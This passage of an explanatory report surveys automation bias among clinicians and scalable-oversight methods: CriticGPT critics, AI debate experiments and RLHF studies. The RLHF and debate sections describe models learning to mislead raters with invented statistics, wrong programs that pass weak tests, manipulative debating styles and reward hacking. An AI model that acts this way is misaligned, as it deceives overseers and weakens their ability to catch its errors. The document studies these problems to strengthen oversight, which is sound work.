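The best kind of help can change as reviewers improve. In the last round of the DeepMind study, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, though weaker raters may also have left. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and help that included reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level now made raters less accurate than no help. Software tested only on new staff could therefore make experienced staff less accurate.

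People also need to find out whether they or the AI were right. In the experiment on AI assistants that were always right or always wrong, people learned which one to trust only when they saw the correct answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should build in and test such learning. In a hospital, the answer may come from a biopsy weeks later, so the software would have to send the result to the radiologist who read the scan.

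Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
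|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A training set in which the AI is always right could have the same effect, so it should include some of the AI's real mistakes.

### Finding the failures in the records

Dratsch and colleagues planted the 12 errors. Without planted errors, overreliance on an accurate AI is hard to detect, because reviewers see few wrong predictions they could accept. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, so a pathologist who accepted every prediction would have been right almost 98% of the time.

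Planted errors show what would happen on the remaining 2%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering scores, but it may have reduced their effect, which the trial couldn't measure without an untrained group.

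Experience helps reviewers refuse wrong corrections in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked something that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. But each figure comes from only 30 readings, and even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed many wrong suggestions. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its senior staff will refuse wrong corrections.

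The records should include what the reviewer did as well as what they concluded. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast scans with wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the scan correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A check of the classifications alone would have counted these cases as successes.

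A company can plant errors in old cases whose answers it knows, so that no patient or customer is affected. It needs a fair number of them, because if a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

The EU's AI Act also addresses this problem. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI output (automation bias). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the EU has since adopted the delay, and the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The trial in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation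 bias may not be enough, so organisations preparing for these rules would do well to measure the bias as well.

Besides automation bias, reviewers can have the opposite problem of relying on an AI too little. To find underreliance, a company has to check the cases where reviewers overrode the AI. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), one group followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than another, and was 2.7 points less accurate as a result. The AI was right 85% of the time, while the answers people preferred to the AI's were right only about 25% of the time, by the paper's estimate.

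The number of overrides doesn't show whether they were mistakes. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, when individual readers disagreed with an AI, consultants were right in 45% of cases and junior residents in 33%. A junior resident in that hospital should therefore defer to the AI more often than a consultant, and a single target for how often staff agree with the AI would be wrong for at least one of them.

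## Checking AI output with AI critics and debaters

People who supervise AI systems often can't judge the work unaided or confirm their judgment later, whereas a radiologist can read a scan without an AI's help and may later see a biopsy result. If an AI writes 5,000 lines of code in an hour, a reviewer with one afternoon can't check every line and may not recognise every mistake. A second AI can look for faults, but the reviewer then has to decide whether to accept its corrections. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

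### Training on approval

Developers use human judgements to train LLMs, so a reviewer's mistakes can affect more than one program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the model for answers that look right, whether or not they are correct.

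Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small LLMs to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers and programs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and they could run the programs.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
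|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests standing in for human ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing convincing statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

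Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this experiment. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that predicted the ratings was never given the passages. The LLM could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer LLM in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human part of the experiment.

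Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Because of their criticism, the increases in the table are a poor guide to ordinary training. The criticism matters less for tasks too hard for anyone to rate accurately, because ratings on those tasks can't reward being right either.

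As a remedy, *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after simulating how the advice would turn out. Critique and debate instead help people find faults before they give a rating.

### A critic that lists faults

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. It works as follows:

1. The critic reads a request and another model's answer, such as a program.
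2. It quotes a piece of the answer and says what is wrong with it, usually for several pieces.
3. The reviewer deletes comments that seem wrong, edits others and adds any faults the critic missed.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2".

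To produce training data, contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug. They then rated critiques of those programs, and the researchers trained the critic to earn high ratings. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good, which gives some protection against the problem that Wen and colleagues studied.

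The critic caught substantially more of the added bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the critic's review to a person's in 63% of comparisons. But the critic also reported trivial or non-existent faults much more often than people did.

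Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also removed some, but not all, of the faults the critic had invented. Raters preferred these joint reviews to unaided ones in 60% of comparisons, no better than the 63% for the critic alone. The reviewers helped mainly by making the reviews more accurate, not by finding more bugs.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that someone had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The 24% may also include wrong corrections that people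 accepted.

McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether critiques improved people's decisions. People had 20 minutes to pick the working one of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, since they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique of each. Even so, this test was the closest to a reviewer's real task, and it suggests that a critic can find many bugs without helping people judge the hardest cases.

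A critic's corrections also become less reliable as the code it checks gets better. Suppose it reports a serious bug in 80% of the programs that have one and in 20% of those that don't.

| Programs with a serious bug, out of 100 | Right reports | Wrong reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |

A reviewer who got used to accepting reports about the first kind of code would make many mistakes on the second, even though the critic hadn't changed.

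### Two AIs arguing before a judge

A reviewer who can't tell whether a critique is right might want to hear a reply to it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, provides one:

1. Two AIs each defend one of two opposing answers.
2. Both write an argument, read the other's and respond, often for three rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the transcript and picks an answer.

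The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The AIs could read the stories, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. In some cases, the judge heard from only one AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

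| What the judge had | Human judges right | LLM judges right |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Letting people ask the debaters questions made no difference. People's confidence did indicate their accuracy, though. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts on debates, and 94% of those were right.

In tests with LLM judges, the researchers made the AIs more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. The added persuasiveness made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. This matters for oversight because training on approval also tends to make an AI more persuasive.

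The verified quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. Their debaters were also ordinary chatbot models trained to be honest, so the results may not hold for an AI that is trying to deceive.

### Judges who start out wrong

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, because people can have strong prior opinions about these but not about a story they haven't read. The study recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either two debaters or a single adviser, and judged it again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite reference sources. The single adviser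 again argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. These averages don't show how many people changed their minds, but we can work that out from the paper's figures.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
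| Single adviser | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate corrected mistaken people no more often than the single adviser did. Its whole advantage came from misleading half as many people who had been right. This is more useful than a simple gain in persuasion for anyone who wants people to reject wrong corrections.

People were also bad at telling the single adviser's right corrections from its wrong ones. They switched 75% of the time when it correctly told them they were wrong, and 51% of the time when it told them so incorrectly. People with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics, switching in 61% of the cases where the adviser was wrong, compared with 39% for sceptics.

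Whether debate is worth using depends on how often the adviser would be right. If people responded to an adviser the same way regardless of its reliability, one that was right 70% of the time would leave them about as accurate as the debate did, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring their accuracy to about 79%. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, or when it might have a reason to mislead.

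The experiment provides less evidence about deeply held beliefs than its subject suggests. The sceptics got 62% of the claims right before any debate, almost the same as the mainstream group's 64%, so their general outlook rarely led them to the wrong answer on a specific claim. Among people who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those who were more than about 70% sure.

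### Debate with newer models

Two larger experiments in October 2026 had less encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people and used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the debaters, who had no hidden text to quote from. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

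Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The rise is statistically significant, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41% to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the judges may have done no better than chance.

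Combining judges' answers helped. When the researchers grouped the answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve the results further.

The results for AI judges were mixed, which matters to a company hoping to save money by having a weaker AI judge the debates. When the researchers gave the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. AI judges with human-like profiles had done better than people in Rahman and colleagues' study, so it is hard to predict which AI judges a debate will help.

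A debater's style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

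The researchers kept only manipulations that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical attempt may work less well. But training a model to win debates would also favor manipulations that work.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

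Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but it may be that better judges look for it anyway.

### From conspiracy theories to code review

In both the debunking and the oversight experiments, people responded to apparent evidence. Facts and arguments accounted for most of the fall in conspiracy beliefs, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could rely on verified quotations. But invented statistics also convinced people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so relying on evidence is safe only if someone or something has checked it.

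Several other differences make it risky to predict a reviewer's behaviour from a conspiracy believer's:

- **How often the correction is right.** Nearly all the theories in the debunking experiments were false, so a person who accepted everything the AI said would usually have been better off. A critic that checks good code may be wrong most of the time.
- **What the person has at stake.** A reviewer has no loyalty to a program that another AI wrote, and so less reason to resist a right correction. They also have less reason to resist a wrong one.
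- **Expertise.** Reviewers may know enough to spot a false claim, but physicians and radiologists have rejected many right corrections from AI, and the experienced programmers in OpenAI's study left some invented faults in their reviews.
- **Repetition.** A believer usually has one conversation, while a reviewer may read the same critic's comments every day. People learned which AI to trust only when they saw the right answers, and for work that nobody can fully check, those answers may never arrive.
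- **Time and pay.** Wen and colleagues paid people twice as much for a right answer about a passage as for a wrong one, and they still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. Careful checking also takes time. Each of Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes, so a reviewer with 200 programs would need about 37 hours.

Training a critic on reviewers' approval might also teach it to report faults that reviewers find believable, so the deliberately added bugs in OpenAI's method are valuable.

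### Reasons for optimism

Recognising a fault is often easier than finding it. A reviewer might need a day to discover that a program loses the last customer in a file, but can confirm it in a minute once an AI critic shows where to look. People can therefore benefit as models get better at finding faults, even if they don't get better at it themselves.

Training a critic can also take much less computing power than building a larger model. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many of the added bugs as their critic did.

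There is some evidence that debate also helps during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted, and the benefit emerged as training went on. This more directly addresses the problem Wen and colleagues raised than experiments with fixed debaters do. But other researchers found that debate training raised accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

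### Reasons for doubt

The most impressive result, 88% accuracy, came from a setting where software could verify the decisive evidence. Without such verification, people who judged debates between much stronger models scored close to chance. Carro and colleagues cite similar findings from 2024 that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

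Oversight may also be harder when an AI is much more capable than its overseer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that a person may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond their reasoning, and proposes that AIs work together to resolve their disagreements instead of competing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

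Critics and debaters may also miss the same errors. If a company uses copies of one model to write, criticise and defend its code, all of them may overlook a particular bug. The reviewer will then see no objection and may conclude that the code is sound.

### Giving the reviewer something to run

A designer can reduce the reviewer's dependence on the critic by requiring it to report faults in a form that the reviewer can test. For code, that could be an input that makes the program fail:

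> This function crashes if the customer list is empty. Running it with an empty list gives a division-by-zero error on line 14.

If the program doesn't crash, the reviewer can reject the correction without judging the critic's reasoning. The software could run the test first and show the reviewer only the reports it confirms. None of these experiments tested this rule, and it wouldn't help with every fault. For example, a critic can't easily demonstrate that a program will be hard to maintain, so the reviewer would still have to judge that kind of comment.
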